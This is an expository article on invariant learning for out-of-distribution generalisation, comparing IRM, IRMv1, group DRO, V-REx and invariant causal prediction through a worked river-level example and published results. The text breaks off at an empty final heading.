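# Invariant learning for out-of-distribution generalisation, and its failure when targets depend on unobserved variables

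## Background: prediction across environments

Invariant learning is a family of methods in statistics and machine learning for making predictions that stay accurate when conditions change. A model takes inputs X, such as the pixels of a photograph or the answers on a census form, and predicts a target Y, such as the animal in the photograph or the household's income. Ordinary training uses any regularities in the data that help predict Y. This is usually justified by assuming that future data will come from the same probability distribution, but the distribution often changes, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a bank starts lending in another country. Invariant learning uses data from several settings to find relations between X and Y that hold in all of them, and discards the rest, in the hope that these relations will also hold in a new setting. The goal is out-of-distribution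 (OOD) generalisation, meaning good prediction on data whose distribution differs from that of the training data.

In the standard illustration, from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), a commercial image-recognition service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "Cow" with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "Water" and "Seashore", and no cow. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turns this into a thought experiment about telling cows from camels. Cows stand on grass in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. Suppose also, for simplicity, that camels stand on sand just as often and that both animals are equally common. Then the rule "green means cow, beige means camel" is right for 80% of the pictures from the first country, 90% from the second and 85% of the pooled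 collection, although it uses only the background colour. In a third country, where only 10% of the cows stand on grass and only 10% of the camels on sand, the same rule is right 10% of the time.

In the training data, the link between grass and cows is strong, but it varies between settings, from 80% to 90%, which is a sign that it may not hold elsewhere. The link between a cow's shape and the label "cow" stays the same. Spurious features are parts of the input whose relation to the target changes between settings, and invariant features are parts whose relation to the target is the same in every setting.

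A model that makes no errors on its training data can still rely on the background. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) describes how a network can reach zero training error on the cow and camel pictures by using the background to classify most of them correctly and memorising the few exceptions. The memorised exceptions don't help with new pictures, so the network misclassifies every new picture of a cow on a beach.

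The same failure occurs in milder form with real photographs. Beery and colleagues collected images from twenty motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten cameras, then tested it on pictures taken by the same ten on other days and by nine new cameras. The error rate was 19.06% for the familiar cameras and 41.04% for the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate for new cameras was still more than double. The mix of species was similar across familiar and new cameras, so it probably does not explain the gap.

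Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) trained several models on cropped images from the same collection. The best, WildCLIP, was right 91.70% of the time at familiar sites and 84.47% at new ones. They also report a much larger fall, from 84.77% to 16.17%, for a model trained on African images and tested on American ones, but the list of species changes there as well as the scenery, so the fall reflects both.

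General-purpose models that answer questions about images can make the same kind of error. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) assembled 124 misleading cues, such as ski poles in the hands of someone who is walking. OpenAI's o3 answered 85.48% of ordinary questions correctly, but only 50.00% of those with a misleading cue, where guessing would score about 41%. The team built the test from errors of an earlier model, GPT-4o, and kept only cues that had a large effect on at least one model. The result therefore shows that such cues could still mislead strong models in early 2025, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

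### Risk, and the worst case

An environment, written e, is a setting (a place, a period, a source) that produces data with its own joint distribution of inputs and target, P^e(X, Y). The risk of a predictor f in environment e is its average error there:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P^e}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big],$$

where the loss ℓ measures how bad a single prediction is, for example by the squared difference between f(X) and Y.

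The ordinary way to train a model is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools the data from all the training environments and chooses the f with the smallest average error. ERM ignores which environment each example came from, and machine-learning practitioners often discard that information on purpose. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, whose makers shuffled digits from different groups of writers so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes. Shuffling makes the test easier to pass but hides which regularities are stable from writer to writer.

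For OOD generalisation the aim is different. Let 𝓔_tr be the environments in the training data and 𝓔_all the much larger set in which the predictor might have to work. The aim is to find

$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f),$$

the predictor whose risk in its worst environment is as low as possible. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives two examples of the two sets. The training environments might be ten countries, and the full set every country in the world. Or they might be blocks of consecutive time in an economic record, and the full set would then include all future periods as well.

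Nobody can compute this maximum, because most of the environments in 𝓔_all have produced no data. And if Y could depend on X in any way in the next environment, no predictor would be better than another. Choosing a predictor therefore requires an assumption about how environments may differ, and the usual one comes from the theory of causation.

### Causes and effects of the target

A structural causal model describes how each variable in a system gets its value, with one equation per variable. Each equation computes its variable from that variable's direct causes and a random noise term. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others as they were. The smallest model that serves the purpose has three variables, a cause of the target, the target, and an effect of the target:

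$$X_1 \longrightarrow Y \longrightarrow X_2$$

Think of X₁ as rainfall, Y as the level of a river and X₂ as the reading on a gauge in the river, all measured as deviations from their averages. The task is to predict the level from the rainfall and the reading. Arjovsky and colleagues work through a model of this shape, with equations

$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0,1),$$

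where N(0, σ²) is Gaussian noise with variance σ². They take two training environments, with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Least-squares regression in each of them gives these rules:

| Inputs used | Rule when σ² = 10 | Rule when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1.00 X₁ | 1.00 X₁ |
| X₂ only | 0.95 X₂ | 0.98 X₂ |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 X₁ + 0.91 X₂ | 0.05 X₁ + 0.95 X₂ |

Only the regression on the cause has the same coefficient in both environments. ERM nevertheless relies mostly on the gauge. With equal amounts of data from both environments, it gives about 0.06 X₁ + 0.94 X₂. This rule has a mean squared error of 0.94 on the training data, compared with 15 for the rule that uses rainfall alone.

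If the gauge deteriorates so that its noise variance rises from 1 to 100, while σ² stays at 15, the error of the ERM rule rises to about 88 and the error of the rainfall rule stays at 15. If the gauge jams at a reading of one million, the error of the ERM rule is close to a trillion. Since 𝓔_all contains every such intervention on X₂, any rule that puts weight on the gauge has infinite worst-case risk. The worst-case risk of the rainfall rule is the largest variance that the noise in the river level can have.

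The distribution of a target Y given all its direct causes, P(Y | X_pa), is the same in every environment that leaves the equation for Y unchanged. That equation is Y ← f_Y(X_pa, ε), where X_pa stands for the direct causes and ε is noise independent of them. Once the values of X_pa are fixed, the distribution of Y depends only on the function f_Y and the distribution of ε, and interventions on variables other than Y change neither. Bühlmann traces this observation back to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943.

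The relation between the target and its effects has no such protection. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(Y \mid X_2) = \frac{P(X_2 \mid Y)\,P(Y)}{P(X_2)}.$$

A new gauge changes P(X₂ | Y) and with it the left-hand side. A wetter climate can also change the left-hand side, even with the same gauge, by changing P(Y). Using an effect as a predictor is risky when environments alter how the effect arises, but it can help when they do not. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) studies the case in which only the distribution of the causes differs between environments, so that the joint distribution factorises as P^e(X₁) P(Y | X₁) P(X₂ | Y). The distribution of Y given both the cause and the effect is then stable, and discarding the gauge reading would lose useful information.

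Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) reasoned in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* that if causes imply invariance, then invariance in the data is evidence about causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests, for every subset of the inputs, whether the distribution of Y given that subset is the same in all training environments. It then keeps only the inputs that belong to every subset that passes. With tests at the 5% level, there is at least a 95% probability that every input it keeps is a direct cause of Y. This guarantee holds even when the environments hardly differ, but then many subsets pass, and the method may keep few inputs or none.

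The method requires the noise in Y to have the same distribution in every environment. This fails in the river example, where the variance of the noise doubles between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues allow such changes and require only that the average of Y given its causes stay fixed. The earlier method's search over subsets of named variables is a bigger obstacle for images, because no single pixel causes much. Arjovsky and colleagues propose invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for a stable representation of the inputs instead of a stable subset.

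Bühlmann shows that for linear models the causal coefficients minimise the worst-case risk when the environments include arbitrarily strong interventions on the inputs. If the interventions are mild, the causal rule sacrifices accuracy for protection that isn't needed. In the river example with σ² = 15, the noise variance of the gauge has to rise from 1 to about 17 before the rainfall rule beats the ERM rule. The ERM rule, which uses the gauge, is therefore the better choice for someone who is sure the noise will stay below that level.

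### Three kinds of change

The distribution of the data can change in its inputs, in the frequency of the target, or in the relation between the two.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, give the example of predicting how cells splice the RNA copied from a gene. Genomic sequences differ between species, but the basic splicing machinery is much the same, so a given sequence should lead to the same result. A model may still need refitting, because a simple function that fits well where the old inputs were concentrated can fit badly where the new ones are concentrated.

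Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays the same. Suppose a medical test comes out positive for 90% of people who have a disease and 10% of people who do not. In a clinic where half the patients have the disease, a patient who tests positive has a 90% chance of having it. In a population where one person in ten has the disease, that chance is 50%. The test's error rates are the same in both groups, so anyone who knows the new frequency of the disease can correct the prediction with Bayes' rule.

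Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X). Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, give the example of using a household's attributes to predict whether it receives food stamps. American states apply different eligibility rules, so households with the same attributes can receive food stamps in one state but not in another.

These categories overlap, since the medical example also changes P(Y | X). The direction of causation between X and Y also matters, and it is not always obvious. Schölkopf and colleagues regard the image of a handwritten digit as an effect of the label, because the writer intends a 7 and that intention produces the marks. Arjovsky and colleagues include the opposite view in a dialogue at the end of their paper. On this view, the picture causes the label, because the labels in most image collections come from people who looked at the pictures,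 so P(Y | X) should be fairly stable.

Invariant learning is designed to handle covariate shift, including large changes in the spurious features. It also handles concept shift when P(Y | X) changes but some part of the input keeps a fixed relation to the target. In the cows and camels example, the animal's shape keeps the same relation to its species in every country, even though the relation between grass and species varies. Label shift does not harm a predictor based on causes if the target becomes more or less frequent because its causes did, as when more rain brings higher rivers. This argument no longer applies if something else acts on the target directly. It also doesn't help in the food stamps example, where no part of the household's record has a fixed relation to the answer.

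How much this limits the method depends on the kind of data. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in the inputs dominate in computer vision because people label images consistently. In tabular data, changes in the target given the inputs are common because of missing variables and hidden confounders (unobserved variables that affect both the inputs and the target), according to the same paper. Reddy and colleagues similarly use causal diagrams to argue that when an unobserved variable influences both X and Y, a change in its distribution can produce all three kinds of shift at once.

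The causal argument for invariance requires conditioning on all of the target's direct causes. When Peters and colleagues introduce the argument, they note that invariance may fail if some causes are left out. Suppose a river's level depends on both rainfall and water from an upstream dam, but nobody recorded when the dam's gates were open. The level for a given rainfall will then differ between valleys and between years, even though the effect of rain on the river hasn't changed. What should a method that looks for stable relations do when a cause is unrecorded?

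## How invariant risk minimisation and related objectives work

Whether a method can handle an unrecorded cause depends on what it holds fixed across environments. Some methods compare the size of the errors in each environment, while IRM compares the best prediction rules. In the river example, this choice determines whether a method predicts the level from the rainfall or from the gauge.

### The constrained problem

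IRM splits a model into two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a predictor w turns the features into a prediction, so the whole model is w∘Φ, meaning w applied to Φ(X). In a neural network, w is the last layer and Φ is everything before it. Arjovsky and colleagues pose the problem

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R^e(w\circ\Phi)\le R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every predictor }\bar w\text{ and every }e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}.$$

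The sum on the left is the ordinary training error. The constraint requires that, with Φ held fixed, no alternative predictor w̄ has a lower error than w in any environment. For squared error and cross-entropy (the usual loss in classification), the best predictor is the conditional average of the target given the features. If w is unrestricted, the constraint therefore means that inputs with the same features have the same average target in every environment, though the spread around that average may differ.

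In the river example, if Φ keeps only the gauge reading X₂, or keeps both inputs, the best coefficients differ between the environments with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, so Φ violates the constraint. If Φ keeps only the rainfall X₁, the best slope is 1 in both environments, so Φ satisfies the constraint.

A representation that discards everything also satisfies the constraint, because the best prediction in either environment is then the average level. The training error rules this out, since always predicting the average gives squared errors of 20 and 40, compared with 10 and 20 for the rainfall rule.

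Checking the constraint for a single Φ requires solving a fitting problem in every environment, and training a network involves trying many representations. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore derive IRMv1, a version that needs less computation.

### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

They begin by replacing the constraint with a penalty:

$$\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}} \Big[R^e(w\circ\Phi)+\lambda\, D(w,\Phi,e)\Big].$$

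Here D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e, and λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of this penalty. With λ = 0, the objective reduces to ERM.

For linear regression there is an obvious candidate for D, the squared distance between w and the environment's own least-squares predictor,

$$w^e_\Phi=\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\big].$$

It turns out to be a bad penalty. Take Φ(X) = (X₁, cX₂) and w = (1, 0), so that c controls how much of the gauge reading gets into the representation. A useful penalty would shrink smoothly to zero as c does. But when c is small, least squares compensates with a huge weight on cX₂, and the distance explodes just before the right answer. For the environment with σ² = 10:

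| c | Squared distance between predictors | Violation of the normal equations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gradient descent on the distance would push c upwards, towards more reliance on the gauge.

The matrix inverse causes the explosion, so Arjovsky and colleagues undo it. A least-squares predictor satisfies the normal equations, which state that its errors are uncorrelated with every feature. The amount by which w violates them gives the penalty in the last column:

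$$D_{lin}(w,\Phi,e)=\Big\|\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big]w-\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\big]\Big\|^2.$$

In the example this equals (σ²c)², a smooth curve with its minimum at c = 0.

Training could shrink this penalty towards zero without changing the model's predictions. For example, multiplying Φ by 0.01 and w by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged but divides the penalty by 10,000. Fixing w prevents this without loss of generality, because Φ can absorb any rescaling or other invertible change of the features. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues show that Φ(X) can even be a single number and w the constant 1, so that Φ(X) is itself the prediction.

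With a single feature and squared error, the violation of the normal equation is half the derivative of the risk with respect to w, taken at w = 1. That derivative also exists for other losses, which gives the final form:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}} \Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].\qquad\text{(IRMv1)}$$

The IRMv1 penalty is positive if multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in some environment. For the ERM rule, 0.06 X₁ + 0.94 X₂, the derivative of the error with respect to this multiplier is +0.59 where σ² = 10 and −0.59 where σ² = 20, so the predictions are a little too large in the first environment and a little too small in the second. The two derivatives cancel in the pooled data, which is why ERM arrives at this rule. IRMv1 squares them before adding, so they can't cancel.

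For a linear rule v₁X₁ + v₂X₂, the derivative in an environment is zero when

$$\sigma^2\big[(v_1+v_2)(1-v_1-v_2)+v_2(1-v_2)\big]=v_2^2.$$

With one environment, the rules that satisfy this equation form an ellipse. With two, the left side doubles as σ² goes from 10 to 20 while the right side stays the same, so both sides must be zero. This means v₂ = 0 and v₁ is either 1 or 0. Only the rainfall rule (v₁ = 1) and the rule that always predicts the average (v₁ = 0) have zero penalty. Larger problems may need more than two environments.

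The penalty is zero at both of these rules and positive in between, so it is not convex, and the result of training can depend on where training starts. Estimating the penalty by squaring a noisy derivative from a small batch of data also gives a value that is too large on average. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the derivatives from two independent batches.

### Other objectives on the same example

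Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest of the training errors,

$$\min_f\ \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(f).$$

This also protects against every mixture of the training environments, since the error on a mixture is an average and can't exceed the largest error in it. In the river example, every linear rule has at least as large an error where σ² = 20 as where σ² = 10. Group DRO therefore fits the noisier environment alone, and its rule is 0.048 X₁ + 0.952 X₂, which relies on the gauge slightly more than the ERM rule. Subtracting a baseline from each error, such as the variance of the target, can stop the noisier environment from always determining the maximum. Here it switches the fit to the other environment, with coefficients 0.091 and 0.909. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, the solution with or without a baseline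 is a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' errors. No weighted average of these two environments' errors gives a rule whose coefficient on the gauge is below 0.909.

Group DRO can stop a model from relying on a shortcut if the shortcut fails in one of the groups. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land and treated each combination as a group. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed waterbirds on land, but a model that relies on the background gets those pictures wrong, so their group has a high loss, and group DRO minimises the highest group loss. Accuracy on the worst group was 60.0% with ordinary ERM and 86.0% with group DRO.

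The second figure required stopping training early. A large network can fit every training picture, and the training error is then zero in all groups, so group DRO has no worst group to improve. On a dataset of celebrity faces, group DRO without extra regularisation had 41.1% test accuracy on the worst group, the same as ERM.

Another approach, common in domain adaptation, is to look for features whose distribution is the same in every environment. In the river example, the rainfall's variance is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second, and the gauge reading's variance is 21 in the first and 41 in the second. The variance of any weighted sum of the two also changes, so the only linear feature with a stable distribution is a constant. This approach therefore discards the rainfall along with the gauge reading.

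Invariant causal prediction rejects the rainfall rule because the variance of its errors is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Peters and colleagues also require the errors to be independent of the chosen inputs. With enough data, the method rejects every other subset of the inputs too, so it accepts none.

With less data, the outcome can be worse. A hundred records from each environment would usually be enough to distinguish a variance of 20 from one of 10, but not a gauge slope of 0.976 from one of 0.952. The test would then probably reject rainfall alone, accept the subsets that contain the gauge, and identify the gauge as a cause of the river's level.

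V-REx makes equal error an explicit goal. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, present it as an extension of group DRO. Group DRO considers mixtures of the training environments, in which every weight is positive. Krueger and colleagues also allow negative weights, for example twice the error in one environment minus the error in another. This stands for a new environment that differs in the same direction as the training environments do, but by more. Protection against ever larger weights of this kind forces the errors to be equal. V-REx pursues the same end with a penalty on their variance:

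$$\min_f\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(f)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(R^e(f)\big).$$

The rainfall rule has errors of 10 and 20, so its variance penalty is 25λ. A linear rule v₁X₁ + v₂X₂ has error

$$\sigma^2\big[(1-v_1-v_2)^2+(1-v_2)^2\big]+v_2^2,$$

which is the same in both environments only if the bracket is zero. That requires v₂ = 1 and v₁ = 0. The one linear rule with equal errors predicts that the level is whatever the gauge shows, and its error is 1 in both environments. As λ grows, V-REx moves from the ERM rule to this one, which is the opposite of what it is for. (Invariant causal prediction does not accept this rule, because its errors are the gauge's noise and are correlated with the reading.)

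| Objective | What it holds equal across environments | Result in the river example |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nothing | 0.06 X₁ + 0.94 X₂ |
| Group DRO | Nothing; it lowers the largest error | 0.05 X₁ + 0.95 X₂ |
| Matching features | The distribution of Φ(X) | A constant |
| Invariant causal prediction | The coefficients and the distribution of the errors | No subset passes |
| V-REx, large λ | The average error | X₂ |
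| IRM | The best predictor on top of Φ(X) | X₁ |

V-REx would do better if σ² stayed at 10 and the environments differed in the gauge instead, with noise variances of 1 and 2. The errors of a linear rule would then differ by v₂² between environments, and V-REx with a large λ would come close to the rainfall rule. Invariant causal prediction would accept the rainfall too. Both methods assume that the target is equally noisy in every environment. Krueger and colleagues state this assumption and report that when it doesn't hold, V-REx does poorly and IRM does well. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes a similar point about group DRO, which should ideally end with equal losses in all groups only if their labels are equally noisy.

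### Coloured digits

A test with equal noise gives a different ranking. Arjovsky and colleagues trained networks to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped 25% of the labels at random, so the shape of a digit predicts its label at most 75% of the time. They then coloured the digits red or green so that the colour matched the label for 80% of the pictures in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Krueger and colleagues added V-REx and group DRO to the comparison:

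| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| ERM on grey pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Colour helps prediction in both training environments, so group DRO does not penalise a model for using it. IRMv1 and V-REx perform fairly close to a model trained without colour information.

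When the environments also differed in how often each class, digit or shade appeared, V-REx did clearly better than IRMv1. IRM's constraint concerns only the relation between features and target, so it does not penalise a model for being less accurate on rare inputs than on common ones. V-REx does, because poor accuracy on an input raises the error in environments where that input is common.

These gains depend heavily on how the penalty strength is chosen. Krueger and colleagues also ran V-REx in DomainBed, a test suite in which researchers choose such settings using only held-out data from the training environments. Average accuracy on the coloured digits was 52.1% for V-REx, 51.8% for IRM and 52.0% for ERM. On three collections of ordinary pictures, the methods were within about 1.5 percentage points of each other. Because colour predicts the label well in the training environments, a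 model that relies on it also scores well on held-out data from them, so choosing settings this way favours a weak penalty.

### How strong the penalty must be

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, analyse what happens to a feature as the penalty grows, with tools from the physics of phase transitions. In their simplest model, the coefficient β on a feature is the product of two weights, β = pq, as in a network with one weight per layer. The objective, up to a constant, is

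$$-a\,pq+\frac{m}{2}(pq)^2+\frac{\mu}{2}(p^2+q^2)+\text{penalty}.$$

Here a = E[XY] measures how strongly the feature predicts the target, m = E[X²], and μ sets the weight decay, a standard small penalty on the size of the weights. The invariance penalty is either quadratic in the weights, (λγ/2)p², or quartic, (λγ/2)(pq)². The number γ measures how sensitive the feature is to the environment, so it is large for a shortcut and small for a stable feature.

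Take the quadratic penalty, and suppose the model barely uses the feature, so that p and q are close to zero and the fourth-order term is negligible. For a given p, the best q is ap/μ. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$\frac12\Big(\mu+\lambda\gamma-\frac{a^2}{\mu}\Big)p^2.$$

If the bracket is negative, a larger p lowers the objective and the model learns the feature. If it is positive, p goes back to zero. The switch happens at the critical strength

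$$\lambda_c=\frac{a^2/\mu-\mu}{\gamma}.$$

A quartic penalty never enters the bracket, so it can't stop the model from learning the feature. It can only make the coefficient smaller.

With a = 1 and μ = 0.1, a shortcut with γ = 1 vanishes at λ = 9.9, and a stable feature with γ = 0.1 only at λ = 99. Setting m = 1 as well, the formula that Wang and colleagues derive for the final coefficient gives these values:

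| λ | Quadratic: shortcut | Quadratic: stable | Quartic: shortcut | Quartic: stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 9.9 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 99 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Between 9.9 and 99, the quadratic penalty removes the shortcut and keeps the stable feature, but the stable feature has already lost a quarter of its weight by the time the shortcut is gone. The quartic penalty never removes the shortcut completely.

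A penalty that matches feature averages across environments is quadratic, whereas the leading term of the IRMv1 penalty is quartic. In the river example, minimising the IRMv1 objective gives a gauge weight of about 0.24 with λ = 1,000 and still about 0.026 with λ = 1,000,000. Near the rainfall rule, the reduction in error is proportional to the gauge weight, while the penalty grows only with its fourth power, so a small enough weight always lowers the objective. With the weight at 0.026, a gauge jammed at a reading of one million puts the prediction off by about 26,000. The rainfall rule solves the exact IRM problem, but IRMv1 reaches it only in the limit of infinite λ.

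The V-REx penalty is also quartic to leading order, provided that a model that ignores its inputs has the same error in every environment. In the river example that error is 20 in one environment and 40 in the other, so the expansion by Wang and colleagues contains an extra quadratic term. The sign of this term favours features that covary more strongly with the target where the target varies more. Rainfall and the gauge both do this, so the penalty leads to the same failure as before.

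Wang and colleagues also trained networks on digits with a misleading bright mark in the corner, then reversed the link between mark and label at test time. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. When the four training environments contained identical digits and differed only in the marks, ERM scored 0.215 and V-REx, with a well-chosen penalty strength, scored 0.735. When each environment had its own digits, and only a quarter as many, ERM scored 0.217 and V-REx 0.545. Accidental differences between the digits may account for part of V-REx's drop, since the penalty treats them the same way as differences that matter, but the smaller samples probably contributed too.

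The formula for the critical strength is also hard to use in advance because it requires γ, the feature's sensitivity. Wang and colleagues point out that observations from a finite number of environments don't determine γ without further assumptions about how the data arise.

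## What the methods assume about environments

In the river example, IRM finds the rainfall rule under favourable conditions. Every record is labelled with its environment, the two environments differ, and only one input is misleading. Guarantees for invariant learning depend on conditions like these, and any of these conditions can fail even when the inputs include every cause of the target.

### Labels and variation

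IRM requires a label showing which environment each example came from. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) states this assumption explicitly. If the environment labels of the cow and camel pictures are shuffled, the background looks as stable across environments as the animal's shape. Some algorithms try to infer missing environment labels from the data.

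Known environment labels can also divide the data unhelpfully. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test in which the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text, but did better when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

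The spurious relation has to vary between the training environments. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) study a linear model in which environments differ only in how strongly the spurious features follow the target. If that strength is the same everywhere, the environments are identical. Every representation then passes the invariance test, and a learner can't identify the invariant features even with unlimited data.

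When environments differ only slightly, the problem is still solvable but needs more data. In the same model, halving the difference between environments quadruples the amount needed. Zhou and colleagues suggest computing each feature's correlation with the target in every environment before training, to see how much it varies. If it hardly varies for any feature, new and different environments will usually help more than extra data from the old ones.

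Variation between environments helps ordinary training too. When Zhou and colleagues increased this variation from none to a lot in coloured digits, worst-group accuracy rose from 61% to 84% for IRM and from 54% to 76% for ERM. The gains are almost equal, so most of the improvement came from the data, not the invariance penalty.

### How many environments

With several spurious features, two environments may not be enough even if every feature varies. Suppose the pictures of cows and camels have two spurious features, the greenness of the ground and the brightness of the sky, each with noise of variance 1. The table gives the average values for cows, and the averages for camels are the same with the sign reversed.

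| | Greenness | Brightness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Country 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Country 3 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Each feature's relation to the species changes between countries 1 and 2, but the relation of their sum to the species does not. A model trained on these two countries can therefore use the sum without violating the IRM constraint, and the sum alone identifies 99.8% of the animals. If shape identifies only 84%, IRM should favour the sum. In country 3, however, the sum identifies only 8% of the animals correctly.

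Rosenfeld and colleagues work out when this can happen. In their model, the target is +1 or −1 and the spurious features are Gaussian, with mean Yμ_e and variance σ_e² in environment e. Take a weighted sum of these features, with weights p of unit length. The best coefficient for a classifier to put on this sum is 2p·μ_e/σ_e², so the sum looks invariant if

$$\frac{2\,p\cdot\mu_e}{\sigma_e^2}=c\quad\text{for every training environment } e.$$

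This is one linear equation per environment, and the unknowns are the d_s components of p/c, one for each spurious dimension. The equations have a solution if there are no more environments than spurious dimensions and the means μ_e are linearly independent. With more environments, they generally have none. In the example, training on country 3 as well would add a third equation for two unknowns and rule out the sum.

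For linear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the invariant predictor is the optimum of the IRM problem if and only if the number of environments, E, exceeds the number of spurious dimensions, d_s. Few collections of photographs meet this condition. With d_s or fewer environments, some representation satisfies the constraint but uses spurious features and has a lower training error. It can keep d_s + 1 − E dimensions of spurious information, which is 91 for 100 spurious dimensions and ten environments.

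Only environments that differ in new ways count towards the threshold. Ten countries with nearly identical landscapes give ten nearly identical equations. Zhou and colleagues therefore require the differences between environments to span every spurious direction. They add that fewer environments can be enough if the spurious features vary in only a few directions.

Counting equations doesn't work for nonlinear representations. Rosenfeld and colleagues draw balls around the typical spurious features of each class in each training environment, large enough to contain almost all the training examples. Their representation outputs only the invariant features inside the balls and all the features outside them. The predictor on top uses the same weights as ERM.

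With 1,000 spurious dimensions of variance 1, a typical example lies about 32 units from the centre of its ball. By the paper's bound, fewer than one training example in ten trillion falls outside balls of radius 39. The IRMv1 penalty shrinks with the square of that fraction, so no realistic amount of training data could distinguish this predictor from the invariant one. In an environment far from all the balls, nearly every example falls outside them, and the predictor acts like an ERM predictor. If the spurious relation is also strongly reversed there, the predictor can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

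This proves that such a predictor exists, but it doesn't prove that training will find it. IRMv1 learned to mostly ignore colour in Arjovsky and colleagues' coloured digits. But those digits were only red or green, and both colours appeared in every training environment, so there were no unseen colours on which the network could behave differently.

### Overlapping inputs

IRM compares the average target for inputs with the same features, so it can compare environments only where they share feature values. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) makes this explicit. Suppose one country's pictures all show daylight and another's all show night. If the representation keeps the darkness of the sky, pictures from the two countries never have the same features. A flexible predictor can then use the grass differently in each country and still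 be optimal in both, so the constraint rules out nothing.

New environments also have to overlap with the old ones. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give an example with two inputs that are 0 or 1. The target equals X₁, and X₂ agrees with X₁ most of the time, more often in some environments than in others. Consider the rule that predicts 1 whenever

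$$(X_1-\tfrac12)+0.9\,(X_2-\tfrac12)>0.$$

The first term always outweighs the second, so the rule makes no errors in any training environment. When error is measured as the share of wrong answers, the rule satisfies the IRM constraint for any number of environments. If X₂ takes the value −5 in a new environment, the rule predicts 0 for every example.

Ahuja and colleagues prove a general version for linear classification when a gap separates the invariant features of the two classes. ERM and IRM both succeed if new inputs stay within the range of feature combinations seen in training, but fail if the spurious features leave that range. If the invariant features can leave it, no algorithm can guarantee success, because several boundaries fit the training data equally well and disagree elsewhere. Linear regression doesn't have this problem, since a line fitted on one part of the input range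 also determines the predictions for the rest.

The proposed remedy is to prefer, among equally accurate representations, the one whose output varies least. On a test of this kind with three environments, it reduced the error from 42% to zero for ERM and from 45% to zero for IRM. With six environments, the error with the remedy was 2% for ERM and 43% for IRM, so combining the remedy with IRM's penalty is not always better than using the remedy alone.

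### A fixed rule for the target

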